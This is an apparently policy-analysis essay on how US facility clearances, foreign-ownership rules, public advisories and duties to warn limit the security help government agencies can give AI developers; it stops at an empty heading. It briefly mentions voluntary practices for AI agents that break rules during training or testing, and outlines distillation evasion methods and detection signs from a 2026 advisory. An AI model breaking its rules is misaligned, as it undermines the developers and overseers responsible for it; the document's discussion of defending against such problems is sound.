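Before a US agency can show a developer classified intelligence, it has to establish that the company and the staff involved may lawfully see it. The company normally needs a facility clearance, which depends partly on who owns and runs the company. Its staff need personal clearances, which go almost entirely to US citizens. A developer that accepts every safety commitment can still fail either check.

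### How a company gets a facility clearance

The rules are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A company cannot apply for its own clearance, according to *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* in eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. A government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must request one on the company's behalf. The company must also need the information for a legitimate government purpose. A developer's wish to know more about foreign hackers is not enough unless an agency has its own reason for wanting the developer to know.

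The need usually comes from a contract to supply something, but the rules also mention "agreements", so an agency could probably sponsor a developer for a partnership under NSPM-11 without buying anything from it. A cleared cloud provider or arms maker could also sponsor a developer whose help it needed on classified work. A developer that has fallen out with one agency may therefore still find a sponsor.

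For most contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which is part of the Pentagon, then decides. The company has to:

- be organised under US law and located in the United States;
- have a record of integrity and lawful conduct in business;
- obtain clearances for its senior manager, its security officer and the head of its insider-threat programme;
- complete a questionnaire about its foreign ties, Standard Form 328;
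- satisfy DCSA that no foreign interest could use those ties to reach classified information.

The three officials must be US citizens, except in rare cases. The eCFR lets one person hold more than one of the posts, which helps small developers. DCSA may also ask for clearances for other top managers, or let the company formally exclude them from access to classified information.

To keep secret documents on its premises, a company needs a facility clearance and a separate approval of its safes, rooms and computers. Until it has that approval, its cleared staff may have to read the documents in a government building.

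### How long clearances take

DCSA does not publish a processing time for facility clearances. Jones, in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide from the recruitment site ClearedJobs.Net, quotes the agency as "unable to provide a timeline". DCSA handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete. Once it accepts a sponsor's request, the company has 20 days to submit its documents and 45 days to submit its managers' fingerprints and requests for investigation. OpenAI says the whole process can take a year or longer.

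Official figures exist for personnel clearances. In the last quarter of 2025, the fastest 90% of cases took an average of 92 days for a Secret clearance and 205 days for Top Secret, according to *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting. DCSA has since begun to report an average for all its cases, which was 243 days for Top Secret, according to ClearanceJobs. Officials spent longer deciding those cases (126 days) than investigating them (97 days).

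None of these numbers is very reliable. Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, notes that the council first reported 104 days for Secret clearances in that quarter, then three months later changed the figure to 92 without explanation. GAO, Congress' auditor, cites a 2023 review that found several intelligence organisations had not recorded their processing times accurately.

Even so, the delay is long enough to matter for the partnerships. If an engineer had applied for a Top Secret clearance on the day Trump signed NSPM-11, a 205-day wait would have ended on 27 December 2026, almost three months after the agencies' deadline.

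Developers can shorten the wait for clearances. Officials can grant a person temporary access, normally for up to a year, if they have found nothing adverse about that person. DCSA can also give the company an interim facility clearance at its discretion. If a developer hires someone whose clearance is still current, the government normally has to accept the earlier investigation, so recruiting from intelligence agencies saves time.

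A report from the Institute for Law & AI on hiring AI experts in a crisis warns that the government's standards on past drug use may disqualify people in places such as Silicon Valley or put them off applying.

### Foreign ownership, control or influence

Under US rules in the eCFR, a company has foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) if a foreign interest has the power to decide company matters in a way that could expose secrets or disrupt classified work, whether or not it has used that power. The power can come from shares, a contract or a say in who sits on the board.

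DCSA weighs the size of the foreign stake, whether a foreign government is behind it, that country's record of spying on American targets, and how sensitive the information is. Even a 5% foreign stake can require a remedy, according to Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication.

If the concern is a loan, a contract or reliance on foreign customers, DCSA can ask the company to change the terms, repay the debt or find income elsewhere. For foreign ownership, it has five standard remedies, listed from mildest to strictest.

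| Remedy | When DCSA uses it | Cost in control |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The foreign holder cannot elect a director and has no right to a board seat | Almost none: the board certifies each year that the holder has no access to secrets |
| Security control agreement | The holder does not control the company but has a right to a board seat | The holder keeps its seat, and at least one cleared American outsider joins the board |
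| Special security agreement | The holder owns most of the company or effectively controls it | The holder keeps some seats, but cleared American outsiders outnumber its directors |
| Proxy agreement | The same | The holder keeps its shares, but cleared Americans cast its votes |
| Voting trust | The same | The holder also transfers legal title to the shares to cleared American trustees |

DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* illustrates the mildest case with a British national who owns 10% of the voting stock but cannot appoint a director. A tougher version of the resolution applies to a minority holder who lacks control but whose ties to the company still worry officials. *Special Board Resolutions and QMPs*, a guide by the consultancy ISI Defense, says this is the most common remedy. If that is right, most cleared companies with foreign investors never have to restructure their boards.

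The other four remedies also require the company to set up a security committee of cleared directors, write a plan to keep foreigners away from classified work, and report to DCSA every year. The company may have to separate its email and networks from the foreign owner's, and it generally cannot share an address with the owner.

A company can get wider access by accepting stricter limits on its foreign owner's control. Under a special security agreement, the owner is still represented on the board, so the company generally needs a separate ruling that its access to the most sensitive categories is in the national interest. For much of the most secret intelligence, the Director of National Intelligence has to agree. A company under a proxy agreement or voting trust doesn't face this restriction, because the foreign owner no longer has a vote, though the owner may keep a veto over a few large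 decisions, such as a merger or the sale of the company.

### A developer with a Gulf investor and a foreign founder

In a hypothetical American developer, a Gulf state's investment fund owns 8% of the voting stock and can appoint one of the nine directors. The founder and chief executive is Canadian, and 200 of the 500 researchers are not US citizens. The NSA sponsors the company for a Top Secret facility clearance so that the agency can brief staff on attempts to steal the model weights.

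The fund's stake and its board seat would trigger a FOCI review. Since the fund is a minority holder with a seat, the likely remedy is a security control agreement. The fund's director could stay on the board but would have to leave the room whenever it discussed anything secret. If the fund gave up the seat, a board resolution might be enough. If the fund could veto the budget or the choice of chief executive, DCSA might decide that the fund effectively controlled the company and ask for much stronger protections.

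The fund's government might also be a large customer of the developer, or have lent it money for a data centre. DCSA could then ask the developer to depend less on that money, which might hurt a fast-growing developer more than having to appoint an extra director would.

The founder's citizenship is a harder problem, because the senior manager must be a cleared US citizen and is supposed to be the person who actually runs the company. The founder could become a citizen, which takes years. He could also hand his job to an American and stay on as a director whom the board excludes from classified information, but few founders would do that to get a briefing.

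He might prefer to set up a subsidiary for secret work, with an American in charge. DCSA examines a parent and its subsidiary separately, and it doesn't always require the parent to have a clearance. This suits a company that wants to sell software to the military. It helps much less against spies, because the weights and the engineers would still be in the parent company, and the subsidiary could not tell the parent what it had learned.

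The 200 foreign researchers do not put the company under FOCI, because employees normally have no power over its management. But they would still be excluded from classified briefings. The rules allow a "limited access authorization" for a foreigner with rare skills that a government contract urgently needs, but this authorization cannot cover Top Secret material or intelligence of any kind, so it would not let them attend a classified briefing about foreign spies.

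The NSA might end up briefing only the security officer, the new American chief executive, a few directors and ten engineers. It would not brief the founder, the fund's director or the foreign researchers. Nor would it brief the other 290 American researchers, who have no need to know. Officials would welcome these exclusions if the warning was that the fund's own government was trying to recruit the company's staff.

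### Anthropic's shareholders

When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, it disclosed that its largest owners were two American companies, Amazon and Google. Amazon was to own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, and their stakes were worth more than $300 billion at the offering price (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Their shares generally carry no votes (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*).

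The foreign investors are harder to see. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, the filing does not individually name holders of less than 5% unless they were selling shares in the offering. Earlier announcements and press reports fill some of the gap:

- Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round of September 2025, as Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025) reported. It did not disclose how much it had put in, according to Maceda, in *Qatar backs US firm Anthropic's $13bln fundraise*.
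- GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, co-led the round of February 2026, and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX took part, according to Institutional Investor. Asianet Newsable relays a Bloomberg figure of more than $4.5 billion for GIC's total investment.
- TSMC Partners, an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, was one of seven suppliers that agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock. Google and Nvidia took $20 billion of it between them, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

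The other five suppliers therefore shared $6 billion. Even if TSMC Partners had bought the full amount, it would own less than 0.5% of a company worth about $1.4 trillion.

None of these foreign holders appears able to elect a director. A company whose members are the seven founders owns a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body of five trustees, generally elects the majority of the board.

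If these reports are complete, a board resolution would probably be enough to address the foreign shareholdings, and DCSA might not require even that. DCSA would have more reason to examine the founders and trustees, because the power to choose directors is itself a ground for finding FOCI. A foreign founder or trustee could matter more to a reviewer than Qatar's investment, though one of seven founders or five trustees could not decide a vote alone. DCSA would also want to know about foreign lenders and large foreign customers.

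A Gulf or Singaporean stake would not by itself keep Anthropic from getting a clearance. Finding a sponsor might be harder. An agency has to want to work with a developer before DCSA reviews its shareholders, and by June 2026 the federal government had blacklisted Anthropic twice, as Fortune (2026) put it.

### Ways round a full company clearance

An agency that is in a hurry, or is dealing with a company that cannot pass the FOCI test, can share what it knows in several other ways, but most of them reach fewer people or convey less information.

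The Department of Homeland Security can sponsor security clearances for individuals at companies that run critical infrastructure, without clearing the whole company. A developer would have to qualify as critical infrastructure, most plausibly as an information technology business. Its head of security could then attend secret briefings in a government building and ask questions, but she could not take documents home or explain the threat to uncleared colleagues. She could still act within her own authority. For example, if she controls the company's network, she could order a server disconnected without saying why.

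In a one-time briefing, or "read-on", a person signs a non-disclosure agreement, learns a particular secret and gets no further access. This would suit an engineer who designed the storage system that a foreign intelligence service is trying to break into, since she could tell officials whether the attack would work and then fix the weakness. But if the service changed its method a month later, officials would have to brief her again.

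In an emergency, the executive order on classified information also lets the head of an agency authorise disclosure to people who would not normally be eligible, but only to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The theft of a model might qualify if officials thought it could help an enemy attack the country, but an ordinary theft of trade secrets would not.

DCSA can grant a limited facility clearance for one narrowly defined contract or purpose. An agency has to sponsor it, give a compelling reason and accept the risk in writing. In exceptional cases, even a company that will not accept a FOCI remedy can get a limited clearance, normally only if the investor's country has a security agreement with the United States. But a company owned or controlled by a foreign government cannot use this route to get the most sensitive categories of information. A developer controlled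 by a Gulf government would therefore miss much of the intelligence a clearance might have given it.

An agency can share tear lines with everyone if it removes all the secrets. A foreign researcher can read an unclassified warning about messages from a fake recruiter and recognise one when it arrives. She may not learn how the agency knows or which intelligence service is behind it, so the company cannot judge whether to check one team or its whole staff.

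The small cleared core that Hersman proposes would work best if it included someone who can approve spending and someone who can change the network. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so a core of 20 would be less than half a per cent of them. That is enough people to block an address or move a server, but not to redesign how hundreds of researchers work, because those researchers will ask for a reason and some will ignore the new rules if they don't get one.

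The agency could also brief another company, as the NSA did in a 2011 pilot when it gave secret data to internet carriers. An AI developer that rents its computers from a cleared cloud provider might get similar protection if the provider watched for known attack methods around the servers that hold the weights. The developer would need no clearance, but it would learn little, and nobody would watch its offices or staff.

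### Developers outside the United States

FOCI remedies cannot make a foreign company eligible for a US facility clearance, because only a company organised under US law can hold one. The French developer Mistral could not get a clearance for itself even if all its shareholders were American, it invited every outside test that Washington wanted and it guarded its weights better than any American rival.

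A foreign developer could set up an American subsidiary. The subsidiary would probably need a special security agreement, a proxy agreement or a voting trust, since the parent would own all of it. If the subsidiary then learned that hackers were inside the parent's data centre in France, it could not warn the parent without the US government's permission. Its email and networks would be kept separate from the parent's to prevent such messages.

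It is more practical for American intelligence officials to warn their French counterparts, who can then brief Mistral under French rules. This takes longer, and the French cannot normally pass on an American secret unless the Americans agree. An American developer with a laboratory abroad has a similar difficulty. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London, and many of its staff would have to get their briefings from British agencies.

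A coalition of governments could therefore reward developers in all its member countries only if each government cleared its own companies and shared intelligence with the others. Hersman thinks a fully joint centre would be too complex and too slow to negotiate. She prefers a network of national bodies that could later include the Five Eyes, provided they can deal with export controls. She notes that the United States and Britain know much more about these threats than most other countries. A developer in a country outside that network might make the same commitments as an American one but get much poorer warnings in return.

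### Who gets into the club

A club that rewards cooperation would admit developers based on their commitments, but clearances depend on other things, such as who owns and manages the company. A company with American owners and managers can get a facility clearance for military work even if it refuses all outside evaluation of its models. A developer that welcomes evaluators may still have to wait a year for its clearance, or replace its chief executive, for reasons unrelated to how it handles risk.

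Officials do have some discretion. DCSA can reject a company that poses "an unacceptable risk" to national security interests. This might cover a developer whose security is so weak that any secret it received would soon leak, but probably not one that keeps secrets well but won't publish its safety tests.

An agency can set its own conditions for sponsoring a developer, such as signing a partnership agreement that includes safety commitments. If the developer later broke the agreement, the agency could end it. The developer would then no longer need secret information for the partnership, and DCSA could close its clearance. But this would not work against a developer that also did secret work for the military, because it would still need its clearance for that work. The threat of losing a clearance would therefore put less pressure on companies that do a lot of government business.

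The agency would still control the briefings. A facility clearance does not entitle a company to attend any particular briefing, since its staff must also have a need to know. The agency could choose not to invite a cleared company that was uncooperative.

The state could also reward a willing developer that fails the clearance test. It can sometimes check a job applicant against government files, or test the company's network by sending a team to attack it, without showing the company anything secret.

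## How public warnings limit what members alone know

The agencies that brief cleared companies in private also publish warnings that anyone can read. Members of a group gain only from what the agencies keep private or tell them before publishing.

### Why agencies publish

Most of the people who could stop an attack have no security clearance. In April 2026 the NSA joined British, Australian and other agencies in publishing advice on networks of hijacked devices that hackers linked to China use to hide where their attacks come from. These devices are often routers in homes and small offices. A secret warning to 20 security chiefs would not have reached the owners, and the hackers would have kept control of the routers.

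Allies also have to act, because hackers might reach an American developer through a supplier in Australia. Agencies can send that supplier a public document without negotiating who may see American secrets, so they often issue a joint advisory, a public security warning from several agencies and sometimes several countries, as they did for vaccine makers in 2020. Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, said in October 2025 that joint advisories were meant to get problems fixed promptly and "buy down risk" across government and industry, according to FedTech's *Federal Cyber Leaders Call for Unified, Action-Oriented Defense Against AI-Accelerated Threats* (2025).

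### Public guidance on AI

In April 2024 the NSA and its partners published advice on deploying AI systems securely. They wrote it mainly for organisations that run models built by others, but they also recommended keeping model weights in an isolated part of the network or in special hardware. A May 2025 guide covered the data used to train and run AI, including ways to detect tampering.

The agencies published more guidance in 2026. *NSA Urges Stronger Security Measures for Model Context Protocol Deployments* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the NSA issued advice in May on a widely used protocol for connecting AI systems to other software. In October the NSA helped write ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents break the rules during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. These documents contain general good practice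 that would help a small developer write its security plan, but a foreign spy service could have predicted most of the advice.

The heads of six cyber agencies in the Five Eyes countries issued a more urgent warning on 22 June 2026 in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They expected advanced AI to transform hacking within months, not years, and urged organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install patches faster, replace unsupported software, restrict access and rehearse for break-ins. They acknowledged that none of this advice was new. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* notes that the statement cites no secret sources and that its reasoning largely matches what outside experts had been saying for months.

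Officials also told journalists that week that the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped to explain the urgency, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, though the statement mentions neither country. A developer that had heard this in a private briefing would have learned it only days before the newsletter's readers. The information would also have been of little use, since knowing that foreign models are improving doesn't help a developer find a hacker on its network.

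### What the September advisory contains

In a much more specific joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls it the US government's most detailed public account of the practice. The advisory deals only with distillation, so it is little help against the theft of model weights or spies trying to recruit engineers.

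According to the agencies, the companies doing the copying buy access through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide the buyer's country. The companies spread their questions over pools of premium accounts so that no account exceeds its limit, and strip out identifying details. A central system sends each question to whichever account or cloud service has capacity left.

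Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs that developers can look for, including accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their maximum use almost at once, and groups of accounts that behave alike. The agencies recommend stricter identity checks. They also suggest slightly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, or secretly switching them to a weaker model, to make the answers less useful for training.

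A private briefing could go further on most of these points.

| Subject | What every reader gets | What a briefing could add |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Six named companies | The people and front companies opening the accounts |
| Target | Versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok | The abilities that the copiers want next from one developer |
| Timing | Activity since at least late 2024 | The date of a planned campaign |
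| Method | Resellers, pooled accounts, central routing | The resellers' names and current internet addresses |
| Role of the Chinese government | It "likely" knew | The strength of the evidence |

US intelligence analysts use "likely" for a probability of roughly 55% to 80%, and they rate their confidence in the evidence separately. They might call something likely because a well-placed agent reported it, or because it fits what the Chinese government usually does. A developer deciding whether to spend $20 million on new defences would want to know which. But officials may withhold the agent's identity and position even in a classified briefing.

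If the agencies were warning about weight theft, the missing details would matter much more. They might suspect an engineer at one developer of planning to copy files before leaving for a new job. Publishing his name would alert him and might ruin an innocent man. A public advisory could only recommend that all developers watch for unusually large downloads by departing staff.

MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports that one of the agencies' recommendations is for model providers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see. A developer that reads the advisory but belongs to no sharing group can't do this, because it sees only its own accounts.

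Chinese companies can read the advisory too. They could make their accounts pause at night and increase the use of new subscriptions gradually, so that the published indicators would catch fewer accounts. This would also hurt any developer that already knew the indicators. The agencies presumably judged that informing the other developers mattered more.

Some developers may have known the details months before the public did. The White House made its accusation in an April 23 memo from its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to agency heads, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* reports that the administration planned to share intelligence about the alleged campaigns with American companies. If agencies briefed some developers that week, those developers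 had the details up to 138 days early, but no public record shows that such briefings took place. The part that was still secret may also have been small, because Anthropic had publicly accused three of the six companies in February.

### The cryptography notice of December 2026

In a public warning on 2 December 2026, the NSA said that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use, but it did not identify the encryption. It told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind designed to withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. It also told them to isolate and monitor any system they cannot fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

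The NSA called the danger "significant". In a joint statement with CISA and the White House's cyber office, it also said that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not reconcile the two statements, according to The National's *US tech companies call for adoption of advanced encryption* (2026). They may be compatible if the discoveries would take years to turn into a practical attack. Foreign spies are already storing encrypted messages that they hope to read later, so a slow attack would still endanger secrets that must be kept for decades.

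Everyone learned the remedy, but a few companies also learned the reason for it. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that "we were briefed on something" and that he couldn't yet give all the details, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. He did not say who had briefed the company.

Knowing the reason for a warning is valuable because replacing encryption takes years. US officials want to finish by 2031. A company that knows which method is weak can replace that one first, instead of having to guess or try to replace everything at once.

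Outsiders started guessing immediately. Prince said that people should assume the concern covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two families of methods that protect much of the internet. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read the NSA's wording as a possible reason to abandon certain elliptic curves sooner, according to Root.cz's Czech report *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí*. The NSA has not confirmed his interpretation. In Cybernews' *No longer a drill*, the researcher Nadim Kobeissi said it was still a hypothesis that such curves were broken. Even so, the NSA had to publish advice specific enough to follow, and experts could use it to narrow down the secret.

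The discoveries also came from the AI companies. The government could hardly reward a developer with information that the developer had just provided, though it could brief the developer's rivals or its cloud provider. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies' joint statement promised closer contact with companies in critical sectors, both individually and as a group. The article mentions no commitments that the companies would have to make in return.

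### Microsoft's advance warnings

For years, Microsoft has privately warned selected security companies about flaws in its software through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), usually two weeks before it publishes the patches. Members use the time to update the products that protect their customers. They sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts China's Early Access to Bug Disclosures, PoC Exploit Code*, which quotes The Register.

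Members' exclusive knowledge lasts only until Microsoft issues a patch, normally on the second Tuesday of the month. Outsiders can then compare the old software with the new to work out what was wrong. Members' customers also benefit before the patch without learning what the flaw is, because their security software can start blocking the attack.

In July 2025 hackers attacked organisations through a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. A researcher had demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest in May. Microsoft saw attacks as early as 7 July, the day before its regular patch day, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. On the usual timetable, members would have received the details around 24 June, so Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked them.

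Nobody has publicly proved that a member leaked the flaw, and the hackers could have found it themselves. Microsoft cut back its warnings anyway. A spokesman said the restriction applied to members in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", which would include China (Bloomberg Tax, *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws*, 2025). Those members now get a general written description of each flaw. They no longer get proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates the attack and could give a hacker a head start (Paganini, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, 2025).

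Microsoft had already blamed a Chinese member for a leak in 2012, and people suspected another leak before attacks on its email software in 2021, according to TecnetOne's company blog post *Microsoft tightens security after SharePoint attacks linked to China*. Microsoft continued the scheme each time, so it evidently thought the early warnings prevented more harm than the leaks caused.

A government could copy Microsoft's two tiers by giving cooperating developers full technical details and everyone else a short description. But Microsoft assigned members to tiers according to the law in their home country, so Chinese security companies lost access to the code whether or not they had leaked anything. An agency worried about leaks might likewise exclude a developer because of where it was based, even if it had kept all its commitments.

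### How many companies to tell

A simple calculation shows why a larger circle leaks sooner. Suppose that each member has a 1% chance of leaking a secret in any week, independently of the others. The chance that the secret survives for two weeks depends on the number of members:

5 members: 0.99^(5 × 2) ≈ 90%

50 members: 0.99^(50 × 2) ≈ 37%

The 1% figure is invented, and the risk varies widely between real members. A company whose government can demand the secret is a bigger risk than one with a careless employee. But a circle of five would probably leave out the cloud providers, equipment makers and smaller developers that a spy could use as a way in. The agency has to decide whether to protect those companies for a short time or the five for longer.

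The harm from a leak depends on who receives the information. A member who tells an outside developer reduces the reward the government can offer, but makes another company safer. If the leak reaches hackers before a patch is ready, they may be able to attack every company that still has the flaw. Agencies therefore have good reason to keep knowledge of unpatched flaws within a very small group, even if they are willing to share most other warnings more widely.

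Agencies also have options between a secret briefing and a press release. Security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol to label unclassified warnings by colour. Red restricts a warning to the people who receive it directly, while amber lets them tell colleagues, and clients who need to know. Green allows sharing within a wider community, and clear allows publication. An agency could send an amber warning to cooperating developers, whose foreign researchers could read it without a clearance. But the labels depend on trust, and a member that ignored one would usually risk only its place on the mailing list.

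### How long the advantage lasts

A developer that learns of a software flaw early usually loses its advantage when the patch comes out, after about two weeks on Microsoft's timetable. A developer that learns how a foreign group operates may keep its advantage for months, until the agencies decide that enough other companies need to know. Some developers may have done so in 2026 with what they learned about distillation.

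Hackers can change internet addresses within days, so a list of hostile addresses soon goes out of date even if an agency keeps it secret. The Pentagon's 2011 pilot had this problem when the NSA's secret signatures arrived too late to be much use. Members of such a scheme need a steady supply of new addresses and would soon lose most of the benefit if the agency stopped sending them.

The name of a suspected employee or the date of a planned theft may never become public. But a warning with such details is useful mainly to the developer concerned, so the other members gain little from belonging to the same group beyond the prospect of a similar warning if a spy service targets them.

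Access to the agency's analysts could stay exclusive to members the longest. After the September advisory, any developer could search for accounts that ran day and night, but a developer with a partnership might also send analysts 40 suspicious accounts and ask whether any belonged to a known reseller. More advisories would not replace that service and might increase demand for it, because each new indicator would give developers more suspicious accounts to ask about.

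## Whether a government can refuse help to an uncooperative developer

Private access to an agency's analysts works as a reward only if the agency will deny it to developers that reject its conditions. That denial becomes hard to justify if a foreign intelligence service then steals a model that the agency could have protected.

### What a refusal costs

Suppose a leading developer has a 20% chance each year of losing its best model to a foreign state, and security help would cut that to 12%. A theft would cost the country $50 billion, of which the developer would bear $5 billion. These figures are invented for illustration. The assumed benefit is larger than in the earlier calculation about a rare warning because the help here is a whole package, including vetting and attack exercises.

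The help lowers the yearly risk by 8 percentage points, so its value each year is:

To the developer: 0.08 × $5 billion = $0.4 billion

To the country: 0.08 × $50 billion = $4 billion

Without the government's help, the developer loses $0.4 billion a year and the country loses $4 billion. The developer will therefore reject conditions that cost it more than $0.4 billion a year. A chief executive who knows how much more the country would lose may reject even cheap conditions, expecting officials to help anyway.

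Suppose a government threatens to refuse help unless a developer accepts conditions, including outside tests of new models, that are worth $1 billion a year to the country. Compared with helping unconditionally, the country gains $1 billion if the developer gives in and loses $4 billion if the developer holds out and the government carries out the threat. The threat therefore benefits the country on average only if the developer is more than 80% likely to give in.

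A refusal is more likely to benefit the country if it is short. If the government refuses for one year and the developer then keeps its commitments for ten, the country loses $4 billion and gains $10 billion. These figures are averages, though, and in the worst case a thief steals the model during that year.

Refusing help can also be worthwhile if it persuades other developers to accept the conditions. If each developer persuaded this way adds $1 billion a year in benefits, the government would need to persuade more than four to make up for the loss. There are only a handful of leading developers, so that could be most of the industry. Refusing a small developer would risk less harm, since the theft of a modest model would do less damage, but large developers might conclude that officials would never dare refuse them.

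The government could instead warn every developer and withhold only the extras, such as vetting and attack exercises. Suppose warnings account for six of the eight percentage points and the extras for the other two. Withholding the extras would then cost the country only $1 billion a year, but it would cost the developer only $0.1 billion, so the pressure on the developer would shrink in proportion to the country's loss.

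Extra security help makes a better reward when it is scarce or when the developer values it for reasons other than security. If a government attack team skips an uncooperative developer, it can visit a cooperating one instead, so the country may lose nothing overall. Faster clearances might let a developer start a profitable government contract six months sooner, so an agency that withholds them puts pressure on the company without making a theft much more likely.

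### Rules on warning victims

US policy on hacking strongly favours warning the victim, whether or not it has cooperated with the government. Barack Obama's Executive Order 13636, *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2013), required the attorney general, the homeland security secretary and the Director of National Intelligence to ensure that agencies promptly produce unclassified reports of cyber threats to specific targets. The attorney general and the homeland security secretary also had to set up a process for getting those reports to the targets quickly. Critical infrastructure companies with the right authorisation could also receive classified reports.

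The order does let officials favour some companies. It tells them to speed up clearances for staff at critical infrastructure companies, starting with those that run systems whose failure could be catastrophic. Officials may not put commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services on the priority list, which probably excludes chatbots. A company gets priority because an attack on it would be dangerous, and it doesn't have to promise anything in return.

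Obama's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (PPD-41, 2016) covers the government's response to cyber attacks. For major attacks, the FBI leads the investigation, which includes looking for other victims, and the Department of Homeland Security leads the technical help. The directive doesn't make the victim's cooperation a condition of help. Officials decide what resources to commit by assessing the risks to the victim, national security, the economy and the public. That assessment leaves room for judgement, and officials could decide that a rich developer with its own investigators needs less help than a hospital.

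The FBI's *Cyber Division Policy Guide* (2017) describes a policy "designed to strongly favor victim notification". Agents should consider warning a victim even when doing so may interfere with another investigation or an intelligence operation, if the warning would protect Americans or US interests from significant harm. Notification is also "required by law and by Department of Justice policy", the department's deputy inspector general, Bill Blier, said in *A Message from the Deputy Inspector General* (2019). The law protects the rights of crime victims, but the attorney general's guidelines under it make an exception where a warning would interfere with an investigation.

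A company that receives an FBI warning doesn't have to give the bureau anything in return unless it gets a subpoena or another legal order, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Cyber Victim Notification Process*. An agent who kept quiet about a break-in because the developer had refused safety tests would therefore violate the bureau's policy and possibly the law.

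These rules have gaps that matter to an AI developer. The attorney general's guidelines define a victim as someone whom a crime has already harmed, so they offer less to a company that a foreign service is only planning to steal from. FBI policy partly fills this gap by covering organisations that hackers have targeted but not yet broken into. Obama's order and directive both deal with computer networks, so neither requires anyone to tell a company that a foreign service is trying to recruit one of its engineers in person.

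A developer that never got its warning would also struggle to do anything about it, because Executive Order 13636, like NSPM-11, creates no right that a company can enforce in court.

### Why the duty to warn does not cover theft

US intelligence agencies have a stricter duty to warn people whose lives are in danger. The Director of National Intelligence set it out in July 2015 in Directive 191, *Duty to Warn*. An agency with credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping must warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting that person. The duty covers foreigners as well as Americans.

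An agency can waive the duty to warn, for example if a warning would unduly endanger its sources or operations. One senior officer should decide whether the information is good enough for a warning, and another should decide on any waiver. If the officers are unsure whether a threat is serious enough, and no ground for a waiver applies, they should warn the person.

These definitions do not cover the theft of a model. A "serious bodily injury" has to create a substantial risk of death or cause serious, permanent disfigurement or impairment. The agencies would normally have to warn a researcher if a foreign service planned to kidnap her, whatever conditions her employer had refused, but Directive 191 would not apply to a plan to bribe her for the model weights.

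Some people read Directive 191 more broadly when it came out. *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?*, a 2015 post on the national security blog emptywheel, argued that the NSA had secretly defined serious bodily harm to include threats to property. On that reading, the agency would have to warn a company such as Sony about a major hack. One reader pointed out in a comment that the directive covers threats to a "place of business", which implies harm other than bodily injury.

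The narrow reading is more convincing. Directive 191 has its own definition of injury, whatever definition the NSA uses for other purposes, and a threat to a place of business could easily involve a bomb that would kill the people inside. Congress later built on Directive 191 in Title 50 of the United States Code, citing its concern about plots, mainly by Iran, to kill Americans.

Clapper did not explain why he left out theft. One likely reason is that foreign services steal data from so many organisations that agencies would have to issue a great many warnings, each with some risk of exposing a source. An agency that would take that risk to save a life may not take it to protect a trade secret.

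None of these rules requires an agency to vet a developer's staff, test its network by attacking it, or do research with it. A government can therefore refuse these services openly. If it wanted to stop warning a developer about hackers, it would have to either hide the refusal or change its policy first.

### Security help for vaccine makers in 2020

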